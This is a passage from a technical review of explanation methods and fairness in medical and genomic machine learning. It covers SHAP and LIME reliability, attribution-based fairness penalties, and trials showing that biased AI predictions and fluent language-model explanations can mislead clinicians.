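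A clearer test would be to explain each patient's prediction twice, once against a shared background and once against their own group, and report carriers' scores separately. Software can already compare gene-level SHAP values between groups. *Single-cell machine learning uncovers genetically anchored, cell-type specific programs of Alzheimer's disease* compared them for 17,926 genes, but grouped people by sex and APOE gene version, not by ancestry.

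### Diseases with few cases

A shortage of cases is a separate problem from a shortage of people from an ancestry group. For a variant with a small effect, the information in a dataset is roughly that of a balanced study with

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{4}{1/N_{\text{cases}} + 1/N_{\text{controls}}}$$

participants. In their study of diabetes, Sharma and colleagues had 24,717 cases and 388,456 controls, all of European ancestry. The formula gives about 93,000, less than a quarter of the people in the dataset. Dropping controls until the classes were equal would reduce it further, to about 49,000. With 500 cases of a rare disease, the effective size can never exceed 2,000, however many controls the researchers add.

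The study was an early attempt to use DeepLIFT in place of the usual method, which tests one SNP at a time. It covered 336,814 variants on chromosome 10. The highest peak in the DeepLIFT scores was in the same place as in the conventional analysis, and some smaller peaks also matched. This suggests that attribution can find a strong signal even when only 6% of people have the disease. The weaker peaks are harder to interpret, because the conventional analysis adjusted for age, sex and ancestry components and the network did not. Sharma and colleagues proposed correcting the imbalance in later work by repeating the diabetes cases, but this would not increase the effective sample size.

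Zhu and colleagues used balanced groups of cases and controls. For coronary artery disease, the rank correlation between the DeepLIFT scores and conventional test statistics was 0.71 among SNPs that passed the strict significance threshold, but about 0.03 among all SNPs with at least weak evidence of an association. The weaker correlation could reflect interactions that only the network detected, but chance would produce the same result.

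### Tissues with few samples

In *Verifying explainability of a deep learning tissue classifier trained on RNA-seq data*, Yap, Johnston and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to recognise 47 tissues in GTEx from the activity of 18,884 genes. The training data had 753 samples of skeletal muscle but only 35 of kidney cortex. They used SMOTE to create synthetic samples until every tissue had about 753, so about 95% of the kidney cortex samples were synthetic. The average F1 score rose from 95.3% to 96.1%.

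Yap and colleagues warned that large classes might dominate an explanation by raising the rank of genes that matter less to small classes. They reduced this risk by ranking genes separately for each tissue and using the same number of test samples for each. But they compared the accuracy of the balanced and unbalanced networks, not their highest-ranked genes, so the study does not show whether imbalance distorted the rankings or whether SMOTE corrected them.

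Their main evidence that the SHAP genes were meaningful is that 98.6% of them also appeared in a conventional analysis of differences in gene activity. This figure pools all the tissues, so a gene counts as a match even if the two methods linked it to different tissues. The conventional list also contained 42% of all the genes, so about 42% of randomly chosen genes would have matched too. Within individual tissues, 72% of the top SHAP genes matched, which is more convincing because only about 3% of random genes would have. In a second dataset, a median of 41 of each tissue's top 103 genes were the same.

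Ancestry is unlikely to explain these results, even though 85% of GTEx samples come from people of European ancestry. Each donor supplied about 18 samples on average, so the different tissues come from largely the same people. In a disease classifier, the cases and controls are different people, so differences in ancestry between the two groups could affect the results.

### How well do researchers check genomic explanations?

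Most studies do not test their explanations enough to detect these problems. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomic papers published between 2010 and 2025. They found that 86% used only one interpretability method, nearly half judged the results by eye, and only 2.81% tested them with laboratory experiments. Most papers described one to three successful examples and did not report how many others had failed. In a manual check of 100 papers, 98% of the language model's answers were correct.

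To see whether the choice of explanation method matters, one study compared five, including DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LIME, on three networks that predict whether a transcription factor (a protein that helps switch genes on or off) will bind to a stretch of DNA. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. The closest pair, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, shared about 13 of their 20 most important positions, or 49% on the overlap measure from the lung-cancer study.

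Zhou and colleagues also compared the explanations with known binding sites. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive site, the typical overlap between the two was above 50% for every explanation method in one of the networks. For SP1 and TBP, it was close to zero. SP1 binds where the DNA letters G and C are common, and TBP where A and T are common, so the network may have learned to recognise the overall mix of letters instead of the site.

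In that case, the explanations may have described the network correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested this by masking the highest-ranked positions, and for SP1 and TBP the prediction barely changed. They conclude that no method reliably found what drove the predictions. But if the network uses the mix of letters across the whole sequence, no small set of positions drives its predictions, and any ranking would fail this test. Ancestry raises the same difficulty because a model can infer it from thousands of variants, each with a score too small to notice.

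Reynolds and Pan tested explanations of a whole-genome model by adding 400 artificial SNPs with known effects to the UK Biobank data and checking how many appeared in the top 1% of scores.

| Type of effect | Share found by the attribution methods |
|---|---|
| Each copy adds the same amount | 100% |
| One copy is enough for the full effect | 39% to 99% |
| Two copies are necessary | 1% to 24% |
| The effect depends on another SNP | 20% to 21% |

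The artificial SNPs had allele frequencies of 5% to 20%, so only about 0.25% to 4% of people would have two copies of the allele. This rarity may partly explain the third row.

To estimate how many top-ranked real SNPs were false positives, they also gave the network a decoy version of every SNP, made by shuffling its genotypes between people. A decoy can score highly only by chance. By this method, an estimated 77% to 92% of the real SNPs in the top 1% had a genuine association with height.

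A SNP can be associated with height without affecting it, and this test would not detect when ancestry explains the association. Shuffling breaks the SNP's link to ancestry as well as its link to height. A SNP that marks ancestry but does not affect height would therefore score higher than its decoy and count as a success. Using only white British participants limits this problem in the study, but a more diverse dataset would need a different test. One option is to shuffle genotypes only between people of similar ancestry. The decoy would then be as good a marker of ancestry as the real SNP, so a SNP that only marked ancestry would no longer stand out.

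## What do fairness-aware explanation methods do, and do they work?

If an explanation serves one patient group better than another, a developer can change the explanation, change the model or report the difference. Methods exist for all three, and they often reduce the gap they target. But most tests used data about loans, income or reoffending. Researchers also mean at least three different things by "fair", so a method that achieves one kind of fairness can work against another.

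### Three meanings of "fair"

Equal fidelity means an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour equally closely in every group. Equal reliance means the model's attributions do not depend on the group. Preservation means that if the model treats groups differently, the explanation shows that difference.

| Method | What it changes | What "fair" means |
|---|---|---|
| LIME with a fairness penalty | The surrogate | Preservation of the model's own unfairness |
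| LIME fitted twice, or trees fitted to rebalanced groups | The surrogate | Equal fidelity |
| Training with masked features | The model | Equal quality of explanations |
| Training with an attribution penalty | The model | Equal reliance |
| Feature importance disparity | Nothing | No fixed definition, because it only reports differences |

BalanceSHAP is not in the table because it balances deaths and survivors, not patient groups.

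*What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with a different threshold for each group. In a medical version with invented numbers, the model flags majority patients when a laboratory value is above 5 and minority patients when it is above 6. In both groups, half of the patients are above 5 and 30% are above 6, with values spread evenly between 5 and 6. The model therefore flags 50% of the majority and 30% of the minority, a gap of 20 percentage points.

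| Surrogate | Fidelity, majority | Fidelity, minority | Gap shown by the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 5 | 100% | 80% | 0 points |
| One threshold at 5.5 | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Separate thresholds at 5 and 6 | 100% | 100% | 20 points |

The threshold of 5.5 gives equal fidelity, but it makes the explanation worse for the majority and completely hides the 20-point gap. Only the surrogate with separate thresholds shows the gap, and it needs group membership as an input. Dai and colleagues ran LIME on their version, in which the minority was 27% of the population, and LIME produced a threshold close to the majority's.

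None of these surrogates gives equal reliance, because the model itself uses group membership. To get equal reliance, the developer would have to replace the model with one that has a single threshold. The change would help if the higher threshold denies care to minority patients who need it. It would be a mistake if healthy members of the minority group naturally have values one unit higher, because a shared threshold would then cause false alarms. The numbers in the table are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one applies.

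*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines equal reliance formally under the name Equal Treatment. If $\phi(f, X)$ is the list of SHAP values for a random person and $A$ is the person's group, the definition requires

$$\phi(f, X) \perp A$$

which means that the SHAP values have the same distribution in every group. Since SHAP values add up to the prediction, the predictions must then have the same distribution too. The reverse is not true, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out, because differences in individual scores can cancel. Equal Treatment is therefore a very strict requirement for a clinical model. If a disease is twice as common in one group, an accurate model will usually violate it.

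### Changing the surrogate

Dai and colleagues added a term to LIME's objective that penalises a surrogate for misrepresenting the difference between groups:

$$\min_g\; \sum_z \pi_x(z)\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \lambda_1\,\Omega(g) + \lambda_2\,\bigl|\mathrm{DP}(f) - \mathrm{DP}(g)\bigr|$$

DP is the difference between two groups in the share of positive predictions, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each penalty. The software calculates DP on LIME's altered copies of the case. Those copies have no true diagnosis, so the penalty cannot use a measure that requires one, such as the share of patients with the disease that the model misses in each group.

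They tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, with a three-layer neural network. They called the results promising but presented the method as a "provocation" to start a discussion, not as a finished proposal. The penalty also permits large errors if they cancel out. A surrogate that wrongly flags 10% of each group and misses another 10% has the same DP as the model, although it contradicts the model for a fifth of the patients.

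Balagopalan and colleagues, whose audit measured fidelity gaps, tried to close them with Just Train Twice. This method first fits LIME's linear model in the usual way and finds the copies on which it disagrees with the complex model. It then fits the linear model again with extra weight on those copies:

$$\min_g\; \sum_z c(z)\,\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad c(z) = \begin{cases}\lambda & \text{if the first fit was wrong on } z\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

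In the threshold example, a first fit at 5 is wrong for minority copies with values between 5 and 6. Giving these copies more weight moves the threshold towards 6, which helps the minority and harms the majority. The fitting step doesn't require group labels, but Balagopalan and colleagues used them to choose the settings that gave the best fidelity in the worst-served group.

Their global surrogate was a small decision tree. Before fitting it, they repeated records from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. The table shows how the gaps in AUC changed.

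| Method | Where the gap shrank | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| LIME fitted twice | Neural networks on three of the four datasets | No improvement for reoffending; gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases, including income |
| Tree fitted to rebalanced groups | Some cases, including the neural network for deaths in intensive care | No significant reduction in most cases; a substantially larger gap for the logistic regression of intensive-care deaths |

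The improvement for LIME on the income data was significant only at the lenient 10% level. With logistic regressions, the gaps were already small, and fitting LIME twice made little difference. Neither method significantly changed overall fidelity.

The intensive-care results for the tree may be largely due to chance. Women were nearly half of the patients, so rebalancing the sexes barely changed the data. The models also predicted few deaths, which makes the estimated differences in AUC imprecise. A better test of the method would use a group that makes up 3% or 4% of a hospital's patients.

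Two groups could also have the same average fidelity even if the surrogate is wrong more often for the actual patients in one of them, because many of LIME's altered copies are quite unlike the patient. In an experiment on income data, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found that most copies lay far from the person whose prediction LIME was explaining, and that the surrogate imitated the model better on those copies than on ones close to the person. The study recommends checking the surrogate's error on the person's own record as well as the average.

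### Changing the model

Other methods retrain the model to make its explanations more alike across groups. *Fairness and Explainability* (2022) tries to equalise the quality of explanations, which it measures by hiding the feature that an explanation ranks highest and recording how much the model's accuracy falls. During training, its method brings the groups' internal representations closer together, both when the top-ranked features are present and when they are hidden. But a small fall in accuracy does not always mean a poor explanation. If patients in one group usually have three clear signs of a disease, hiding one changes little, even if the explanation correctly ranked it first.

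A more common approach is to penalise differences in the attributions themselves. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) introduced a measure of these differences and two ways to repair a model after training. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, then built a similar measure into training. They matched each person with the most similar person in the other group. If $e_1^{(i)}$ and $e_2^{(i)}$ are the attributions for the two people in pair $i$, the penalty over $k$ pairs is

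$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl\|e_1^{(i)} - e_2^{(i)}\bigr\|_1$$

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all features. SHAP was too slow to run at every training step, so the method used gradients instead, which roughly doubled the training time.

Wang and colleagues tested small neural networks on one artificial dataset and six real ones on topics such as income, credit and law school. They altered three of the real datasets to make them less fair. To measure success, they compared SHAP values for 100 matched pairs using a statistical test whose p-value is high when the two groups' explanations are similar. The average p-value rose from 0.158 to 0.917, and accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.5%. A high p-value only means that the test did not detect a difference, which is also likely when a group has too few patients to form many pairs.

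The gap in positive predictions usually narrowed as well, from an average of 0.191 to 0.122. But on COMPAS it widened from 0.239 to 0.261, even though the explanations became more similar. Equal reliance does not remove a difference already in the data. When Wang and colleagues instead trained models to give both groups the same share of positive predictions, the models tended to favour the disadvantaged group to offset that difference. A developer may therefore have to choose between treating similar people alike and giving groups similar outcomes.

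Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, compare two explanations of a model's prediction for the same person. Both use Integrated Gradients, but one compares the person with the average member of group 0 and the other with the average member of group 1. Both averages come from people with the same true outcome. The method penalizes the distance between the two explanations after rescaling them to the same size. A second penalty encourages equalized odds, which requires the model to have the same true and false positive rates in each group.

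On four non-medical datasets, the difference between explanations fell by 65% to 82%, and predictive performance stayed about the same. On COMPAS, the difference fell from 0.193 to 0.034. A fall was expected because the training directly minimised this difference.

Popoola and Sheppard's results give better evidence that equal outcomes and equal explanations are different goals. Across 140 trained models, the correlation between the outcome gap and the explanation gap was only 0.244, and within the income data and COMPAS it was close to zero. They also report that the equalized-odds penalty alone widened the explanation gap on COMPAS by 14%, but this rise, from 0.030 to 0.034, is smaller than the variation between repetitions in their main experiment (0.006).

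The COMPAS figures need caution for two more reasons. First, the model without penalties had a difference of 0.193 in the main experiment but 0.030 in the later one, which is smaller than the penalised model's difference in the main experiment. Second, the F1 score of 0.967 is surprisingly high, given that Wang and colleagues' networks reached an accuracy of only 68% on COMPAS. The inputs or the target may have been different, or an input may have revealed the answer.

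### Differences that cancel

The most relevant medical study of an attribution penalty is *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*. It begins with the fact that two groups can have the same average score for different reasons. Suppose a network turns an image into $D$ hidden features $z_1, \dots, z_D$, and its last layer adds them up with weights $w_k$:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k z_k$$

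The attribution of feature $k$ is $\phi_k = w_k z_k$. For patients in group $a$ with true diagnosis $y$, the output gap is their average score minus the average for everyone with that diagnosis. The attribution gap is the same difference for one feature:

$$\Delta^{\text{out}} = E[s \mid a, y] - E[s \mid y], \qquad \Delta_k = E[\phi_k \mid a, y] - E[\phi_k \mid y]$$

The constant $b$ disappears in the subtraction, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The output gap is therefore the signed sum of the attribution gaps:

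$$\Delta^{\text{out}} = \sum_{k=1}^{D}\Delta_k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |\Delta^{\text{out}}| \le \sum_{k=1}^{D}|\Delta_k|$$

In an invented example, the two features are how irregular a skin lesion's border is and how much its colour varies. The table compares women with skin cancer to all patients with skin cancer.

| Feature | Weight | Women's average minus overall average | Attribution gap |
|---|---|---|---|
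| Irregular border | 2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Varied colour | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Output gap | | | 0 |

The average scores match, so a check of the outputs finds nothing. But if a new camera records colour so poorly that the feature no longer contributes, the −0.4 disappears and women's scores are 0.4 above the average. The study measures how much of the difference is hidden in this way with a cancellation ratio:

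$$C = 1 - \frac{|\Delta^{\text{out}}|}{\sum_k |\Delta_k|}$$

The ratio here is $1 - 0/0.8 = 1$, so the attribution gaps cancel completely. A ratio of 0 means no cancellation.

The attribution penalty is the sum of the absolute attribution gaps, averaged over groups and diagnoses and divided by the number of features. The study added it to three existing penalties that encourage equalized odds:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \lambda_{\text{attr}}\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}}{D}$$

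The researchers trained 960 models. One set classified photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, with men and women as the groups. The other detected glaucoma from maps of retinal nerve-fibre thickness, with Asian, Black and White patients as the groups. The researchers measured how unequal the groups' error rates were using the equalized-odds difference, which they report in percentage points.

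| Data | Existing penalty | Difference, existing penalty alone | Difference, attribution penalty added | Reduction | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | MeanEodd | 5.52 | 4.20 | 23.9% | 0.735 to 0.347 |
| Skin lesions | Fairret | 5.90 | 3.79 | 35.8% | 0.631 to 0.446 |
| Skin lesions | DiffEodd | 5.99 | 3.67 | 38.7% | 0.775 to 0.440 |
| Glaucoma | MeanEodd | 8.30 | 6.09 | 26.5% | 0.732 to 0.460 |
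| Glaucoma | Fairret | 8.34 | 7.17 | 14.0% | 0.680 to 0.291 |
| Glaucoma | DiffEodd | 7.20 | 6.55 | 9.0% | 0.825 to 0.438 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, changed by no more than 0.4 points. The total attribution gap fell by between 42.5% and 82.0%.

The reductions of 9.0% to 38.7% are probably too optimistic. For the table, the researchers chose the settings and decision thresholds that gave the smallest difference in the test data, among those with good enough accuracy. They had 25 combinations of settings to choose from with both penalties, but only five with an existing penalty alone. If the results varied only by chance, following a normal distribution, the best of 25 would be better than the best of five by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of one percentage point, that would be 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.65-point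 improvement in the last row.

The study's main analysis fixes the threshold at 50% and measures the area covered by each method's best compromises between accuracy and fairness, rather than choosing a single setting. Adding the attribution penalty enlarged this area by 1.5% to 10.6%, and all six confidence intervals were above zero. However, this analysis also compares the best of 25 settings with the best of five, and the confidence intervals do not correct for that. Testing equal numbers of settings and choosing among them with separate validation data would show how much of the improvement is real.

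It is also unclear what a smaller attribution gap means, because the attributions belong to hidden features rather than to regions of the image or signs that a doctor would recognise. In principle, the network could add border and colour before the last layer, creating a single hidden feature with a gap of $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$. The gap would vanish, but every patient would receive the same prediction as before, and the poor camera would still cause the same problem. The lower cancellation ratios therefore do not prove that the networks used more similar evidence from men's and women's images.

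The identity holds only when the last layer is linear, and it covers only average scores. Groups with the same average score can still have different error rates if scores vary more in one group.

### Reporting differences without removing them

A developer can also leave the model and the explanation alone and look for groups in which a feature has unusual importance. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, define the disparity for a feature $j$ and a subgroup $g$ as the difference between its average attribution in the subgroup and in the whole dataset:

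$$\mathrm{FID}(j, g) = \left|\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{x \in g}\phi_j(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\phi_j(x)\right|$$

One fairness-aware explanation method searches for the subgroup and feature with the largest disparity. Checking every subgroup is impractical because the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of characteristics considered, such as sex, ethnicity and age. The method turns the search into a series of ordinary classification problems. It can also use continuous characteristics such as age without dividing them into bands.

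Chang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets about students, reoffending, bank customers and income, using SHAP, LIME and two other measures of importance. In about half of the comparisons, a subgroup defined by several characteristics had a larger disparity than any subgroup defined by a single characteristic. The disparities also appeared in data that the search had not used.

One subgroup in COMPAS, largely Native American and African American men, made up about 9% of the training data. The number of previous offences mattered much more to the model's predictions for this subgroup. The model was also about 1% less accurate for them, and its false positive rate was about 1% higher. Training a separate model for the subgroup raised accuracy by 7% and lowered the false positive rate by 7.5%. Removing the number of previous offences from the original model moderately reduced the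 unfairness but noticeably worsened performance. An analyst who saw the disparity could also ask whether police treat these men differently, which would affect how many offences are on their records.

Chang and colleagues stress that a large disparity does not prove that a model is biased. In a linear model, a feature's average SHAP value in a subgroup is its weight times the difference between its subgroup average and its background average. A subgroup of older patients will therefore have a large disparity for age, even if the model treats age the same way for everyone. Ratios can also mislead when the overall average is close to zero. The study found a subgroup in which age had 225 times its usual importance according to LIME, but the average over the whole dataset was almost zero because positive and negative scores cancel.

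*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) applies Shapley values to group fairness by treating the groups, instead of the inputs, as the players. Like feature importance disparity, this method measures unfairness without removing it. An advantage for hospitals is that people who know the disease can decide how to respond.

### Axioms and impossibility results

In their 2026 survey, Popoola and Sheppard propose a general definition of fair explanations: among people who are the same in every way relevant to the task, explanations should have the same distribution in each group. They also propose five axioms.

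| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Process consistency | Similar people in different groups receive similar explanations |
| Counterfactual stability | A person's explanation stays the same if only their group changes |
| Distributional parity | Explanations have the same distribution in every group |
| Actionability symmetry | Acting on an explanation costs each group about the same |
| Epistemic accessibility | People in every group can understand, contest and use the explanations |

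The fourth axiom is better suited to a loan applicant who could pay off a debt than to a patient whose risk comes mainly from age, which the patient can't change. No existing measure covers the fifth axiom, and Popoola and Sheppard say that testing it requires studies with people.

A model can also satisfy some of the axioms while violating others. The earlier hypothetical model, which gives neutrophil count a weight of −0.3 for everyone, satisfies process consistency and counterfactual stability because two people with the same inputs receive the same explanation. But it violates distributional parity because people with the Duffy-null phenotype have lower counts and so receive higher average scores.

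None of the five axioms requires an explanation to describe the model accurately, so fidelity has to be a separate requirement. A useless tool that gave every patient the same scores would satisfy the first three axioms perfectly. The general definition also depends on which characteristics count as relevant. For example, different explanations for people with and without the Duffy phenotype are fair if the phenotype is relevant, but not if it is only a stand-in for ancestry.

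Popoola and Sheppard argue that tools such as SHAP and LIME cannot certify that a model is fair when they have access only to its inputs and outputs. These tools query the model on a limited set of cases, and a fair model and an unfair one can produce identical outputs for all of them. An audit can still find real problems. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that explanations can also hide a model's reliance on sensitive characteristics.

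Suppose that one input to a model is a proxy for ethnicity, such as a postcode, and another is a legitimate predictor. Caraker and colleagues prove that if the two are strongly correlated and about equally important, auditing a single trained model to see which ranks higher is close to a coin toss. Retraining the same model with another random seed could reverse the finding. If three protected characteristics each have such a proxy, and the three results are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is $(1/2)^3$, or 12.5%. Averaging over many models and reporting such inputs as tied avoids this false precision.

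*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a model is fair, because two groups' data can differ in unlimited ways and any finite list leaves some of them unchecked. It also shows that features can keep their predictive signal when some of their information about the group is removed, but not when all of it is. In practice, developers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in group differences.

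### Can equal attributions hide something real?

The main objection to making attributions alike is that patients sometimes differ for good reasons. The penalty that compares a person with two group averages shows how this can cause harm. For a linear model, before rescaling, the difference between the two explanations for input $j$ is

$$w_j(x_j - b_{j,0}) - w_j(x_j - b_{j,1}) = w_j(b_{j,1} - b_{j,0})$$

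where $b_{j,0}$ and $b_{j,1}$ are the group averages. The patient's own value $x_j$ cancels. What remains is the input's weight times the difference between the groups, so the penalty discourages the model from using any input whose average differs between them.

If two groups have average neutrophil counts of 2.8 and 4.2 billion per litre, and a linear model gives the count a weight of −0.3, the count's average contribution to the prediction differs by 0.42 between the groups. The only way to reduce this difference in a linear model is to move the weight closer to zero. Neutrophil counts would then have less effect on predictions for everyone, including patients whose counts are dangerously low because of chemotherapy.

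One response is to compare only patients with the same true outcome, as Popoola and Sheppard's penalty and the skin-lesion study do. This accounts for a disease being more common in one group. It does not help when the normal range differs between groups, because Duffy-null patients would tend to have lower counts than other patients among both the infected and the uninfected.

Wang and colleagues match similar people across groups, which avoids penalising a model just because the groups have different averages. Two patients with a neutrophil count of 2.0 receive the same score in the linear model, so there is no difference to penalise. But this is the wrong comparison when the same value has a different meaning in each group. A count of 2.0 may be normal for a Duffy-null patient and a warning sign for someone else, and an accurate model should treat them differently. In a small group, the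 closest match may also not be very similar.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, these penalties lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.9 percentage points. But a small overall loss can include a much larger loss in one group. If a group makes up 4% of patients, a 10-point fall in its accuracy lowers the overall figure by only 0.4 points. Developers who use such a penalty therefore need to check accuracy and calibration separately in each group.

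In the best case, the penalty pushes a flexible network towards a better feature, such as the neutrophil count relative to the patient's own normal range. The attributions would then become more alike because the model had improved. This can happen only if the inputs indicate who has the Duffy-null phenotype and the data include enough of these patients to learn from.

A model can be unfair even when it relies on the same features in every group. Chang and colleagues repeat an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which schools steer bright students towards finance in the majority group and towards mathematics in the minority group. A model that looks for finance students in both groups misses the bright students in the minority. A fairer model would have to rely on different features in different groups, which an attribution penalty discourages.

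The objection is even stronger when a developer changes the explanation but not the model. Comparing each patient only with their own group makes the average SHAP values zero in every group, but in the Duffy-null example it hid the model's overestimate of the patient's risk. If a developer decides that a difference between groups is unjustified, they should correct the model and then explain the corrected model as faithfully as possible.

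## Do explanations help clinicians notice a biased model?

A faithful explanation of a biased model protects patients only if someone recognises the bias and acts on it. When researchers gave clinicians deliberately biased predictions, heatmaps did little to help. Later experiments suggest that a fluent explanation from a language model can make wrong advice more convincing, although the clearest evidence comes from studies of people without medical training.

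### A trial with deliberately biased predictions

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the most direct test of this question in the medical journal JAMA. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to review case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

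Each clinician assessed two patients without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, and heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

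| Predictions | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and heatmaps recovered only about 2.3 of those points. The 95% confidence interval for the recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the true effect could range from slight harm to recovering almost two thirds of the loss. With the ordinary model, heatmaps added 1.5 points, which could also be due to chance.

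These heatmaps pointed to the right problem, but a clinician still had to interpret them. A bright patch over a bone does not show that the model is responding to low bone density, or that low bone density is a proxy for age. A bias is also a pattern across many patients. Pneumonia is a reasonable diagnosis for an 84-year-old who is struggling to breathe, so a clinician who sees three biased predictions is unlikely to notice that the model predicts pneumonia for almost everyone over 80.

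### Written explanations and wrong advice

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation, including text from a language model. In one experiment, 623 members of the public decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In another, 153 primary care doctors named the skin disease in a photograph, and 320 medical students did the same task for comparison.

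The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three added a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Each person assessed 12 images, half of light skin and half of dark skin. For each member of the public, the AI was right about 10 of the 12. The table shows how the public's accuracy changed, in percentage points.

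| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. This could widen differences between patient groups. Suppose that advice raises users' accuracy by $g$ points when it is right and lowers it by $l$ points when it is wrong. If the model is right for a share $p$ of a group's patients, the average change in accuracy for that group is

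$$\Delta = p\,g - (1-p)\,l$$

For groups A and B, the changes differ by

$$\Delta_A - \Delta_B = (p_A - p_B)(g + l)$$

The sum $g + l$ is 23.2 points for the prediction alone and 34.5 for the written explanation. Applying the formula to three levels of model accuracy gives these changes:

| Share of predictions that are right | Prediction alone | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +6.3 | +10.0 |
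| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |

If the model were right for 90% of the majority and 70% of a minority group, written explanations would help both groups more than the prediction alone, but the gap between the groups would grow by 6.9 points instead of 4.6. If the model were right less than about 58% of the time for a group, results for that group would be worse with the written explanation than with the prediction alone. This is a rough calculation from results for the public, and it assumes that people react to advice the same way for both groups.

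Doctors appeared to resist wrong advice. Without AI, the primary care doctors' first choice was correct for only 11.5% of images. AI advice raised this by 21.5 points, and wrong predictions had almost no effect on accuracy with any of the displays. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They gained 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference (−20.7 to 4.4 points) includes zero.

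The evidence that doctors resist wrong advice is also weaker than it looks, because few of their initial answers were correct. About half of the doctors made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and each of them saw two or three wrong predictions, for about 190 decisions in total. If 11.5% of their initial answers to these images were correct, wrong advice could have overturned only about 22 answers, or five or six for each display. In the JAMA trial, where clinicians' initial accuracy was 73%, biased predictions clearly lowered their accuracy. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, likewise found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies.

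### When a wrong answer looks well supported

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that cites medical texts to support its answers. 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw the model's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

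The doctors' judgement of the sources was closely related to whether they followed the model.

| Situation | No source seemed to support the model | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

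When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source can be about the right disease without containing the evidence needed to answer the question.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad sources, and the doctors rated the sources after seeing the model's answer. A doctor who was already unsure may have been more likely both to see support in a source and to change their answer. The study had only 23 cases and no comparison group that saw the answers without sources. Part of the overall improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

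In another experiment, Umerenkov and colleagues found that a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the accompanying diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), which describes that result, also reviews randomised trials in which doctors used either GPT-4 or conventional resources. Those trials can show whether access to the model helps, but not how much of the effect comes from its explanations.

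### Skin tone and AI advice

AI advice can also widen a gap in diagnostic accuracy between patient groups even when it comes with no explanation. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of 46 skin diseases to 389 dermatologists, 459 primary care doctors, and other physicians. Across all participants, the first diagnosis was 4 percentage points less accurate for dark skin than for light skin.

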